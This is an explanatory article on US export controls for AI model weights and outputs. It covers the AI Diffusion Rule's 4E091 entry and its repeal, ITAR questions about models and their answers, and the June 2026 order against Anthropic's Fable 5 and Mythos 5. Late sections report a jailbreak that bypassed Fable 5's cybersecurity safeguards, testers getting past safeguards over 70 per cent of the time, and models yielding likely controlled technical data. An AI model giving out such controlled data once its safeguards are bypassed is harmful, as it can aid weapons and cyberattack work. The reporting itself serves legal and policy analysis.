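Congress never passed the ENFORCE Act, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the existing statute to control model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. It also extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world.

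BIS relied on its general powers under ECRA rather than section 1758, so it avoided that section's process for identifying emerging technologies, which had produced little since 2018. ECRA also let it issue the rule without first asking for comments.

### Counting to 10²⁶

The entry covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, the same reporting threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. Parameters meant every value the model learned in training, including all the weights. An operation was a single mathematical step, such as a multiplication. Developers had to count the operations in the original training and any later training, but not those used to collect and select the data.

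A technical note in the entry showed how to estimate the total. Take one layer of a network with 3 inputs and 2 outputs, which has 3 × 2 = 6 weights. To process one piece of data, the computer does a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or 12 operations. To work out how to correct the weights afterwards, it does twice as many again, or 24. The total is 36, which is six operations per weight for each piece of data. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* pieces of training data, the estimate is therefore:

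operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

A language model's training data is counted in tokens, which are short strings of text, often parts of words. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 20 per cent over the threshold. Training it on half as many tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and 4E091 would not cover its weights, although the file would be just as large.

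The estimate assumes that the model uses every weight for every token, but many large models use only a fraction of them. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its weights for each token, its training would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold.

A developer might also try to lower the count by having a large model write training text for a small one, which can pick up much of the large model's ability with less computing. If more than a tenth of the training operations involved unpublished text from a single model, BIS required the developer to add the operations used to generate that text. If that model's weights were unpublished too, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a company trained a small model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, half of them on text from a private model that had taken 9 × 10²⁵ to train. The small model would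 count as at least 1.1 × 10²⁶, so 4E091 would cover it.

### Exemptions that depended on open models

The entry did not cover published weights. BIS applied its ordinary publication test in § 734.7, so a developer who posted a model openly took it out of the EAR, regardless of how much computing was used to train it. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also judged that, for now, the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks, much as the NTIA had advised in July 2024.

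Many companies train an open model further and keep the result private. BIS controlled these models only if the further training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. If the percentage refers to the original training, a company that started from an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations could use up to 5 × 10²⁵ more without its model being controlled. But the reference is ambiguous, because the entry has two notes numbered 2 and they concern different quantities. BIS's explanation of the rule also gave the fixed limit as 2 × 10²⁵. The figure in the entry was the legally binding one, but a company close to the limit would have wanted to confirm it with BIS.

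BIS also exempted closed models that open ones had overtaken, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a model when a better one was free to download. Its explanation described the exempt models as "less powerful" than the best open one, but the entry itself compared amounts of computing. It exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. This threshold could rise as open models improved, but BIS did not want better training methods to lower it.

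The table applies this test to the closed model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The figures for the open models are invented.

| Best open model | Operations needed to match it | Does 4E091 cover the closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| One well behind the leading closed models | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| A new one, stronger than the closed model | 3 × 10²⁶ | No |
| A new one, stronger than the closed model but trained by a very efficient published method | 8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

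In the second case, the closed model is no longer controlled, although nothing about it has changed. The third case does not fit BIS's reasoning, because a company that had trained its model inefficiently would still need a licence to export it, even though it is worse than a model anyone can download for free.

A developer could decide for itself that the exemption applied if it relied on BIS guidance, or on technical opinions from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. Otherwise it could ask BIS to classify the model.

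### Who could receive the weights

BIS required a licence to send 4E091 weights to any country, including close allies, but it created License Exception AIA ("Artificial Intelligence Authorization") for some companies. The exception applied if a company and its ultimate parent were both based in the United States or any of 18 favoured places: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Norway and ten members of the European Union.

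| Recipient of controlled weights | Result |
|---|---|
| French company's data centre in Paris, with the required security | No licence, under AIA |
| Canadian company's data centre in Kenya, with the required security | No licence, under AIA |
| Polish company in Warsaw | Licence needed; officials would presume refusal |
| German subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence needed; officials would presume refusal |
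| Kenyan customer who sends prompts to a model on an American server | No new requirement |

Poland belongs to both NATO and the European Union, yet it was among the less favoured countries, along with Israel and Singapore, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). In the firm's reading, Washington thought these countries' governments had not yet adopted strict enough controls of their own on chips and computing power.

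The last row of the table reflects BIS's aim to let people everywhere use American models through apps and programming interfaces while keeping the weights in a few secure places. The Commerce Department took a much stricter view of foreign access in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

### Conditions for storing weights

License Exception AIA applied only if the recipient kept the weights in a facility that met three groups of security conditions. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a page in an online collection of AI laws, reproduces these conditions in full. The facility had to meet the US government's standards for cloud systems that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server area could not have windows. The site needed either 24-hour guard patrols or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response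 time.

Staff with unescorted access had to pass vetting. The operator had to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. It also needed a programme to detect employees who might steal or leak the weights.

The most specific conditions dealt with copying over a network. The operator had to store the weights on devices that no other organisation used. For every interface that gave even indirect access to the weights, it had to work out how fast the interface needed to send data for its legitimate purpose, and cap the rate there. If the weights could leak out within six months at that rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface secured against attempts to extract the model.

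A trillion weights stored at two bytes each fill two terabytes. Spread over six months, that is about 127 kilobytes a second. If a chatbot sends each user 200 bytes of text a second, about 630 simultaneous users would reach that rate. Almost any commercial service would therefore have needed the narrow interface, which most developers presumably offered already.

BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to meet these conditions, but it had stopped enforcing the rule by then. The conditions were meant to prevent theft and did not require anyone to test how a model behaved.

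### Weights trained abroad and on rented computers

A developer in Abu Dhabi could train a model without exporting anything from the United States. BIS covered such models with a new "foreign direct product" rule, which made 4E091 weights produced outside the United States subject to the EAR if the data centre that produced them used advanced chips or servers that were themselves subject to the EAR. BIS treated the data centre as a factory, the chips as its machinery and the weights as its product. The weights remained subject to the EAR even if they were later trained further on other chips.

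If the Abu Dhabi developer kept its weights private, it would therefore have needed U.S. government permission to send them to an office in India. Gibson Dunn called the scope of this rule "breathtaking", since most advanced chips depend on American technology somewhere in their production and few closed models of that size could fall outside it. The firm also doubted that BIS could enforce the rule, and asked how foreign developers would learn that the United States claimed authority over their models.

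If the American subsidiary of an Indian company rents a cloud cluster in Texas, trains a model there and receives the weights there, no export has taken place yet, but the subsidiary can send the weights to its parent in seconds. BIS added this situation to its list of "red flags", the warning signs that exporters are supposed to look into. It presumed a substantial risk of unlicensed export whenever a provider helped to train a 4E091 model for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the favoured places.

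The provider could still sell the service. It was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. If the weights then left the country without a licence, BIS might accuse the provider of aiding a violation. BIS was stricter with data centres abroad. A company that bought advanced chips under License Exception AIA needed BIS's permission to use them to train 4E091 models for customers from outside the favoured places.

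### Technology or software

BIS put weights in group E, for technology, although its explanation of the rule calls AI models "software programs". It did not defend the choice, but the explanation suggests a reason by distinguishing the code, which programmers write, from the weights, which training produces. Under export law, software means programs, and weights without code are numbers rather than a sequence of instructions. BIS also had no need to control the code, since it believed that competitors could often find it in public documents or reconstruct it.

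Weights are an odd kind of technology, however, because the term normally means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. The neighbouring entry, 4E001, for example, covers know-how for the computers and programs listed elsewhere in the same category, but 4E091 named no other item that the weights were information about. Software is a better label for what weights do, because a computer uses them much as it uses object code, and an engineer cannot read them to learn how to build something.

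Classifying weights as technology mattered most for foreigners inside the United States, because the deemed export rules cover technology but not object code. A laboratory in California that gave a complete copy of the weights to a visiting researcher from a Chinese university therefore counted as exporting them to China. This closed a gap, since weights worth billions of dollars can fit on a small storage device.

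It would also have caused trouble for American laboratories, which employ many foreign engineers, so BIS exempted permanent staff of companies based in the United States or the other favoured places. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American developer could work on the weights without a licence. The exemption removed most of the practical burden of classifying weights as technology, but it did not cover short-term visitors or staff of companies based elsewhere.

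Even with the exemption, it was unclear what counted as a release. A visitor who tests a model sees only its answers, and one who scrolls through the weights learns almost nothing. The concept suits blueprints much better than weights, because a trained person can understand a blueprint by looking at it, while weights are dangerous only if someone copies and runs them.

The choice was also hard to reconcile with the government's earlier position. In 1996 President Clinton told officials not to treat encryption software as technology, because he wanted to control it for what it did rather than for the information it contained. BIS also wanted to control weights for what they could do, but it classified them as information. The label made no difference for openly posted models, since the exclusion for published material covers both technology and software.

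### BIS's reasons and the objections

BIS feared that advanced models would help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and improve foreign armies' planning. It focused on weights because they were the hardest part of a model to replace. Training a new set took several months and thousands of advanced chips, which BIS already restricted. Without a control on weights, a country that could not buy the chips might obtain weights that someone else had trained. Anyone with the weights could also remove a model's safeguards more easily, and copies from a single theft could circulate permanently.

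BIS hoped to slow the spread of each generation of models enough for researchers to study the risks and develop protections first, but it did not expect to prevent that spread forever. This aim was more modest and more realistic than the one behind the early encryption controls. BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because developers already stored the weights of models below that level around the world and foreign companies offered equivalents.

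Training compute was a convenient measure because developers know before training how much they will use, but it was only a rough guide to danger. BIS's example of a dangerous model was one trained on chemical or biological data. Yet 4E091 lacked the lower threshold that Biden's 2023 order had set for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so a specialised biology model trained with 10²⁴ operations fell outside 4E091. The exemption for overtaken models had a similar weakness, because a model with mediocre average scores on common benchmarks could still be unusually good at designing toxins.

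The fixed threshold would also have covered more models every year. According to BIS, leading developers were using several times more computing power each year to train their largest models. Gibson Dunn expected BIS to keep raising the threshold.

Stranger still, the exemption for published weights let a developer post its weights for everyone, including the Chinese armed forces, even though it could not send them to one company in Warsaw without a licence that officials would probably refuse. Security researchers had complained of the same effect when BIS first proposed to control hacking tools. BIS could reply that no open model was powerful enough to matter in January 2025, but the entry would not have stopped a developer from publishing a much stronger model a year later.

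Foreign governments and the chip industry objected mainly to the other half of the rule, which capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could receive. The model-weight control was part of the same rule, so it was dropped too.

### How the rule ended

Gibson Dunn had expected the Trump administration to keep enough of the rule that companies should prepare for it. But in May 2025, days before the compliance date, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS also promised to formalize the rescission in a Federal Register notice and issue a replacement later, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

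BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce 4E091, but the control number stayed in the regulations until BIS published the formal rescission 18 months later. Many accounts date the repeal to May 2025, but an agency cannot repeal a regulation by announcing that it will not enforce it.

| Period | Was 4E091 in the regulations? | Did companies have to comply? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January to 14 May 2025 | Yes | Not yet |
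| 15 May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | Yes | On paper, but BIS had said it would not enforce the rule |
| From 19 November 2026 | No | No |

In the middle period, a developer that sent controlled weights to Warsaw without a licence would have broken the regulation as written. It could expect no penalty from the officials then in office, but later officials might have penalised it. Lawyers were also unsure which other parts of the rule still applied, because some parts had only codified earlier BIS guidance. When the Commerce Department wanted to restrict Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, it wrote to the company instead of reviving 4E091.

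The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally ended the control with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on publication on 19 November 2026 but remained open to public comment. The rule rescinded the regulations that had implemented the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS noted that nobody had ever enforced them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that 4E091 was among the provisions removed. BIS kept a few others, including the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made advanced chips.

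The Commerce Control List no longer has an entry for model weights. Closed weights that are subject to the EAR should therefore be classified as EAR99, the category for unlisted items, unless the model was made for a purpose that another entry describes. A developer can send EAR99 weights to a company in Warsaw or São Paulo without a licence. It still needs one for embargoed countries and for prohibited users or uses, and BIS can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. Published weights remain outside the EAR. The rule that treated foreign weights as the product of American chips no longer covers any items.

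### Licensing the chips behind a rented computer

The November rule deals mainly with a gap in the chip controls. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

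BIS added a licence requirement for the chips, in a new § 744.24, rather than declaring the rental an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that gives significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS decides applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator must get the licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one.

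Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Chips in BIS's strictest category score at least 1,600, but a chip needs 4,800 to qualify on this score alone, and 2,500 chips at that level would reach the limit. At 16 bits per operation, such a cluster performs 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. It would need more than four years at full capacity to reach the 10²⁶ operations that defined 4E091, or about ten years at a more realistic 40 per cent. The limit is therefore much lower than it would need to be to catch only the training of the largest models. BIS also wanted to restrict the computing that companies use to run trained models.

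Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among several sites, because BIS adds up data centres that are networked to work as one. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. It also required a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. It made an exception for chips going to companies headquartered in the United States or with an ultimate parent there, if the exporter reports the shipments.

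Wiley concluded that the rule considerably narrows the 2009 position without overturning it. The method depends on an export or a transfer abroad, so it does not obviously reach an American data centre that bought its chips in the United States and rents them to a Chinese customer. Morrison Foerster considered some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

The November rule controls only the chips, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule had also controlled the weights trained on them. If BIS licenses a data centre in Malaysia to serve a Chinese developer, or if the developer stays below the limit, the developer can train a model there and take the weights to China without any control number applying to them.

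## Whether a model or its answers can be munitions, 2025–2026

The repeal of 4E091 removed model weights from the Commerce Control List but did not affect the Munitions List. If a model is a defense article, its developer needs State Department approval to export it, whatever Commerce decides. A model's answers may be controlled even if the model is not.

### Models built for a listed task

Export control lists cover items that meet specific technical specifications, as SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out. A general-purpose model is hard to match to such a list, because its developer does not build it for one task and may discover some of its abilities only after training. A model built for a single military task is easier to match. Several entries in eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* describe tasks that engineers can give to neural networks:

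- steering an aircraft away from hostile threats without input from the pilot
- flying drones in a swarm that avoids collisions, keeps formation and adapts to changing conditions
- identifying military targets automatically in images that combine several bands of light
- analysing radio and other electromagnetic signals for intelligence purposes
- simulating the conditions that a nuclear explosion creates, or their effects

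None of these entries mentions AI or weights, and most describe complete systems. Weights on their own would usually come under the ITAR as software, which includes algorithms and logic flow according to the definitions reproduced by CustomsMobile, a trade regulation website. Software "directly related" to a defense article is technical data, so the choice between technology and software, which was awkward for BIS, matters less here. The ITAR's deemed export rule applies to all technical data and has no exception for object code. A contractor in California that gives a foreign engineer the weights of a missile guidance model has exported them, whether they are classed as technology or software.

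After a 2014 revision, the State Department decided that exporters might read the entry for intelligence software as excluding some software for analysing intelligence. In July 2015 it restored the words "analyze and produce information from" and added "software", as a temporary measure until that December. It has renewed the measure repeatedly, most recently in August 2026 for two more years. A model trained to interpret intercepted radar signals fits the current wording well. If the measure lapses in August 2028, the entry will cover only systems and equipment, and the model's status will be less clear.

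### What "specially designed" means for a tuned model

Many entries cover only items "specially designed" for a purpose. Software meets that test if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance the entry describes, or if it is for use in or with a defense article. The exclusion for general-purpose software then removes most commercial models from these entries.

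Suppose a company trains a model that can read text and images, and sells it to hospitals and banks. An army then buys a copy to plan its supplies. The exclusion applies because the company's design documents and marketing plans show that it developed the model with no particular product or type of equipment in mind. The army's later use does not change that.

The company then tunes a copy of the model to recognise warships for the seeker of an anti-ship missile. Under the ITAR, development includes modifying an existing design, so the tuning is a new development, this time for a known weapon. The tuned weights are software for use in a defense article, and the company can't rely on the exclusion for them, though the original weights keep their status.

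A company cannot keep the exclusion by deliberately ignoring facts about a military use, because officials may infer knowledge from that. "Knowledge" also includes awareness that the use is highly probable. But another exclusion covers software that its maker developed for both defense articles and unlisted products, again if documents from the time prove it.

These exclusions apply only to entries that use the words "specially designed", according to the text of the rules on Lexaris, a legal monitoring site. The entries for drone swarms and nuclear simulations do not use those words. The table applies the rules to invented cases.

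| Model | Likely status under the ITAR | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model that an army also uses | Not a munition | Its maker had no particular product in mind |
| Copy tuned for a missile's seeker | Munition | It is software for use in a defense article |
| Engine-monitoring model planned from the start for both fighter jets and airliners | Probably not a munition | Documents show mixed use |
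| Model that controls a swarm of delivery drones | Possibly a munition | The swarm entry has no exception for civilian drones |
| Model that predicts nuclear blast damage for civil defence planners | Probably a munition | The simulation entry has no exception for civilian purposes |

A general-purpose model could also write a nuclear simulation program on request. The more natural reading is that the program is the "simulation tool", just as a compiler does not become a munition because an engineer uses it to build missile software. Someone might still argue that the ability to write such a program makes the model a simulation tool.

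Military funding and classified data can also bring a model under the ITAR. One entry covers developmental electronic systems funded by the Defense Department, unless the contract identifies them as being for both civil and military use. A laboratory that hopes to sell the same system commercially therefore has good reason to get that statement into the contract. Many categories also cover any part or system that a company is developing with classified information, which could include a model trained on classified data for a military aircraft. For start-ups that work with the Defense Department, Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* treats the status of weights, training data and simulation environments as a harder problem than that of hardware.

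### The catch-all and defense services

Category XXI, which holds items that have no entry of their own yet, is the only category that could plausibly cover a general-purpose model as a whole. The Director of the Office of Defense Trade Controls Policy alone decides whether to use it. The exclusion for general-purpose software would not protect a model that the Director had placed in the category. The State Department would have to argue that the model gives a critical military or intelligence advantage, which is easier to imagine for a model that finds flaws in military networks than for one that mostly drafts emails. Even if a company already had a ruling in its favour, the department could supersede it with a new ruling or a change to the list.

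Under the ITAR, a "defense service" includes helping a foreign person design, make, repair, operate or use a defense article. If a popular chatbot were designated a defense article, an American consultant who taught a French bank to use it would be performing a defense service and would need State Department approval. The munition category fits general-purpose models badly because it rests on the assumption that nearly everyone who handles the item is in the arms business.

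The same definition can apply to a company whose model is not a munition. An American developer that helps a foreign navy tune an ordinary commercial model for its missiles is assisting with a defense article, so it performs a defense service even if it sends no weights abroad.

### Answers as technical data

eCFR's *Technical data* defines technical data as the information needed to make or use a defense article, and excludes general descriptions of a system. Detailed specifications for a listed radar component may be technical data, but a textbook account of how radar works is not.

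The definition of technical data depends on what the information is for, not who wrote it. In Just Security, staff of the Law Reform Institute, a legal policy group, conclude that an AI answer containing controlled design details is technical data, just as a leaked blueprint with the same details would be. They apply the same reasoning to "technology" under the EAR. The Harvard Law Review essay considered this theory as a defence of the June 2026 order to Anthropic, but doubted it.

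The institute also tested whether models can produce such information. It worked with a specialist who had analysed commodity jurisdiction requests for the State Department, and asked publicly available models from four leading US developers about several categories of defense article. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR-controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers asked plainly, without jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). They kept the categories secret so that nobody could use the results as a guide.

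The tests are good evidence that the problem exists, but they don't reliably show how large it is. The institute presented them as a proof of concept, not a full measurement of what models can do, and the items weren't designed to check whether the answers were correct. Accuracy matters legally because a wrong specification is hardly information that anyone needs to make a weapon. The secrecy is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the specialist's judgement, and only the State Department can give a binding ruling.

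### Who exports an answer

If a user in China gets a controlled design from an American model, somebody has exported technical data. The user cannot sensibly be the exporter, because the user is the recipient. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item abroad, while the ITAR use the term without defining it. The institute concludes that the developer is the exporter, at least when it hosts a closed-weight model and gives the user access to it. The developer can screen users, add safeguards or withhold the model.

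A developer could argue that it resembles a cloud provider, which supplies computing power but does not export what its customers calculate. The comparison is weak when the model supplies the expertise, because a cloud customer who designs a missile part has to know how to do it, while a chatbot user may contribute only the question. The comparison is stronger when the user brings a nearly finished design and asks for help with one equation.

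Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government does not have to prove intent. A developer could therefore be liable even if a user had tricked the model. The institute cites research in which professional testers got past models' safeguards more than 70 per cent of the time, so relying on safeguards alone would be a considerable risk for a developer.

### Why public sources do not settle it

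Developers train their models largely on public text, and many of the models' answers only repeat it. Those answers will often qualify for the exemptions for public material, but a developer cannot assume that all do. The ITAR's test is stricter, so an answer copied from an open web page could be exempt under the EAR and still count as technical data under the ITAR.

The developer sends a chatbot's answer to one user, much as an engineer might reply to a private letter, so the answer does not become public just because anyone can use the chatbot.

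A model can also combine scattered facts into an unpublished design. The ITAR already apply to an engineer who reads public papers and works out a new missile part, so it would be odd to exempt a model that does the same. But the engineer knows what she is designing, whereas a model may produce a controlled detail during an ordinary conversation about materials. If the model only collects facts that a competent reader could find in an afternoon, controlling the answer prevents little harm, much as the NTIA reasoned about open weights. The case for control is much stronger when the model works out a missing dimension or solves a design problem.

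### Why a model cannot check its own answers

A specialist may need hours to decide whether a technical document is controlled, but a chatbot replies in seconds. To classify an answer before giving it, the chatbot would have to compare the content with both control lists and work out whether the same information had already been published through a suitable channel.

Complying with the EAR would also require knowing the user's nationality and location. Sending a file to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, while giving it to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be illegal. Users can hide their location and lie about their nationality, and they have more reason to do so the more they stand to gain.

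A developer could instead make its model refuse every question close to a controlled subject. But the two lists cover so much of aerospace, electronics, biology and manufacturing that the model would refuse legitimate questions from many students and engineers. Those users could turn to Chinese models from DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose developers face no comparable restrictions. The EAR let BIS relax a control when foreign companies offer a comparable item, but BIS assesses items one at a time, and a foreign model may be able to produce information that falls under dozens of entries. This objection is weaker if the foreign models' answers are noticeably worse, because restricting American models may then still slow a weapons programme down.

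### Staff and safety testers

Developers can do more about their own employees, whose nationality they know. Staff often use models that are more capable than the public versions and do not yet have all of the public versions' safeguards. If a foreign engineer in San Francisco gets controlled information from such a model, the company may have made a deemed export.

The institute recommends technology control plans, which universities, national laboratories and defence contractors already use to keep controlled information from unauthorised people. An AI developer's plan would include logs of internal conversations with models, staff screening and training, digital and physical security, and regular audits. The logs would let the company find and report a mistake, but someone would still have to recognise the controlled information in them.

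Safety testing is a harder case because testers deliberately try to obtain dangerous information. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, describe the problem of testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Many of the best specialists are Canadian, British or from the European Union, so showing them a model's answers, or even a detailed test report, may be an export. A licence can take a month or more, while developers often want to finish testing within weeks. A company may respond by using only American testers or by testing less.

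The munition category is stricter than the dual-use one. Under the EAR, some biological information can go without a licence to nationals of the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which works against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The ITAR require approval for almost any foreign recipient, and their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover biological agents. Either the Commerce Department or the State Department can approve repeated transfers to named people over several years, which would help a company with a stable team of testers.

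In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general permission to test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licences. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a narrower exception for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records and accept audits. They also pointed out that export liability gives developers a reason to find out what their models can produce, because they may have to answer for the outputs. Khawam and Schnabel work at the Law Reform Institute, so their article is not independent support for the institute's legal theory, but OpenAI's request shows that at least one large developer takes the problem seriously.

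### What the agencies could do

For public models, the institute wants the State and Commerce departments to focus on the most dangerous subjects and accept that no developer can block every controlled answer. Officials would expect strong safeguards for the most sensitive weapons information, ask for less elsewhere, and consider what foreign models can already provide. This is more realistic than strict liability for everything a chatbot writes, but the departments would have to tell developers which subjects matter most. A public list would also help weapons makers, so officials might have to share some of it privately.

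The State Department does not appear to have issued guidance on AI answers by December 2026. Its August 2026 rule on intelligence software did not mention such answers. Congress requires the department to review the Munitions List every three years, and it could use those reviews to address models built for weapons. A new entry on the list would not settle the status of answers, because that depends on the definition of technical data in a different part of the ITAR.

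## The June 2026 licence order against Anthropic's models

Until June 2026 the Commerce Department had never used export law to stop people from using an AI model. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added cybersecurity safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence to export, reexport or transfer Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere. This included foreign engineers on its own staff in California, unless they were lawful permanent residents. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

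Under the letter, Anthropic could still give foreign users access if it obtained licences. But it had none that evening and could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

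### Eighteen days

| Period | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 June | Licence needed for every foreign person; offline for everyone | The same |
| 26 to 30 June | No licence for listed organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees | Licence still needed; still offline |
| From 30 June | No licence | No licence; Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July |

Lutnick named the exempt organisations in an annex to a second letter, dated 26 June. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The relief for foreign staff applied only to Mythos 5, and not to Fable 5, the version that Anthropic had made safe enough for the public. On paper, a Brazilian engineer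 at Anthropic could therefore work on Mythos 5 again but still needed a licence for Fable 5.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks that the two models "now presented". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that nobody explained which changes had persuaded officials. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with new programs, called classifiers, that screen requests and block more cybersecurity tasks. For a time, an older model would handle some routine coding and debugging instead. Anthropic also promised the government access to future models before release, information about jailbreaks and misuse, and resources for joint research.

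### Two accounts of a jailbreak

The order followed a report of a jailbreak for Fable 5. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), the report came from a researcher at Amazon and reached officials through the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated the bypass, which would let someone operate a cyber weapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export law as a last resort when the company refused.

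Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. The government and outside testers had spent thousands of hours probing Fable 5's safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

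Both sides agreed that someone had bypassed a safeguard, but they disagreed about how much this would help an attacker. The public evidence does not settle the question. The government has not published its technical assessment, and Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to play the report down. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, though their signatures are not evidence that they had seen the demonstration. If other public models could do the same work, as the company maintained, removing Anthropic's two would have prevented little harm. The NTIA reasoned the same way about open weights in 2024.

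Anthropic's dispute with the government made the order harder to assess. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein wrote that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. This is reason to suspect unequal treatment, but does not show that the concern about Fable 5 was a pretext.

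### A worldwide order from a rule about named countries

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One, § 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specified exports if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. This power covers any item subject to the EAR, so BIS did not need a control number for the models.

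Mayer Brown thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave this fear some factual basis. The order's reach is harder to justify, because it used a rule about military intelligence in named countries to restrict people anywhere, including, for example, a schoolteacher in Portugal. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

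Commerce could defend the order's breadth by pointing to the word "diversion". A Russian intelligence agency would be unlikely to open an account in its own name, and it might well use one in Portugal. Since Anthropic could not verify nationality, a ban limited to the named countries would have been easy to evade. This defence is reasonable, but it does not explain why Lutnick's order left Americans unrestricted, since the agency could just as easily use an American's account.

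The second power was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), the provision of section 1758 on interim controls for emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The provision is not tied to particular countries, so it suits a worldwide order better. Read literally, however, it applies only to technology that officials have already identified through a process involving several departments and public comment.

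Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. As S&P Global (2026) reported, he distinguished is-informed letters from licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. His answer is adequate for § 744.22(b), the military-intelligence rule, but hard to reconcile with section 1758, the emerging-technology statute, which Congress built around a shared process. Commerce could therefore skip the interagency review under the military-intelligence rule, but that rule did not obviously cover the teacher in Portugal. The emerging-technology statute did cover her, but it seemed to require the review.

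Sanctions law, which does not depend on the idea of an export, would have been an alternative. The Treasury Department already uses it to restrict some cloud-based services to Russia. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, however, this route is even shakier, because the sanctions statute protects "informational materials" and the Treasury has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### What Anthropic might have exported

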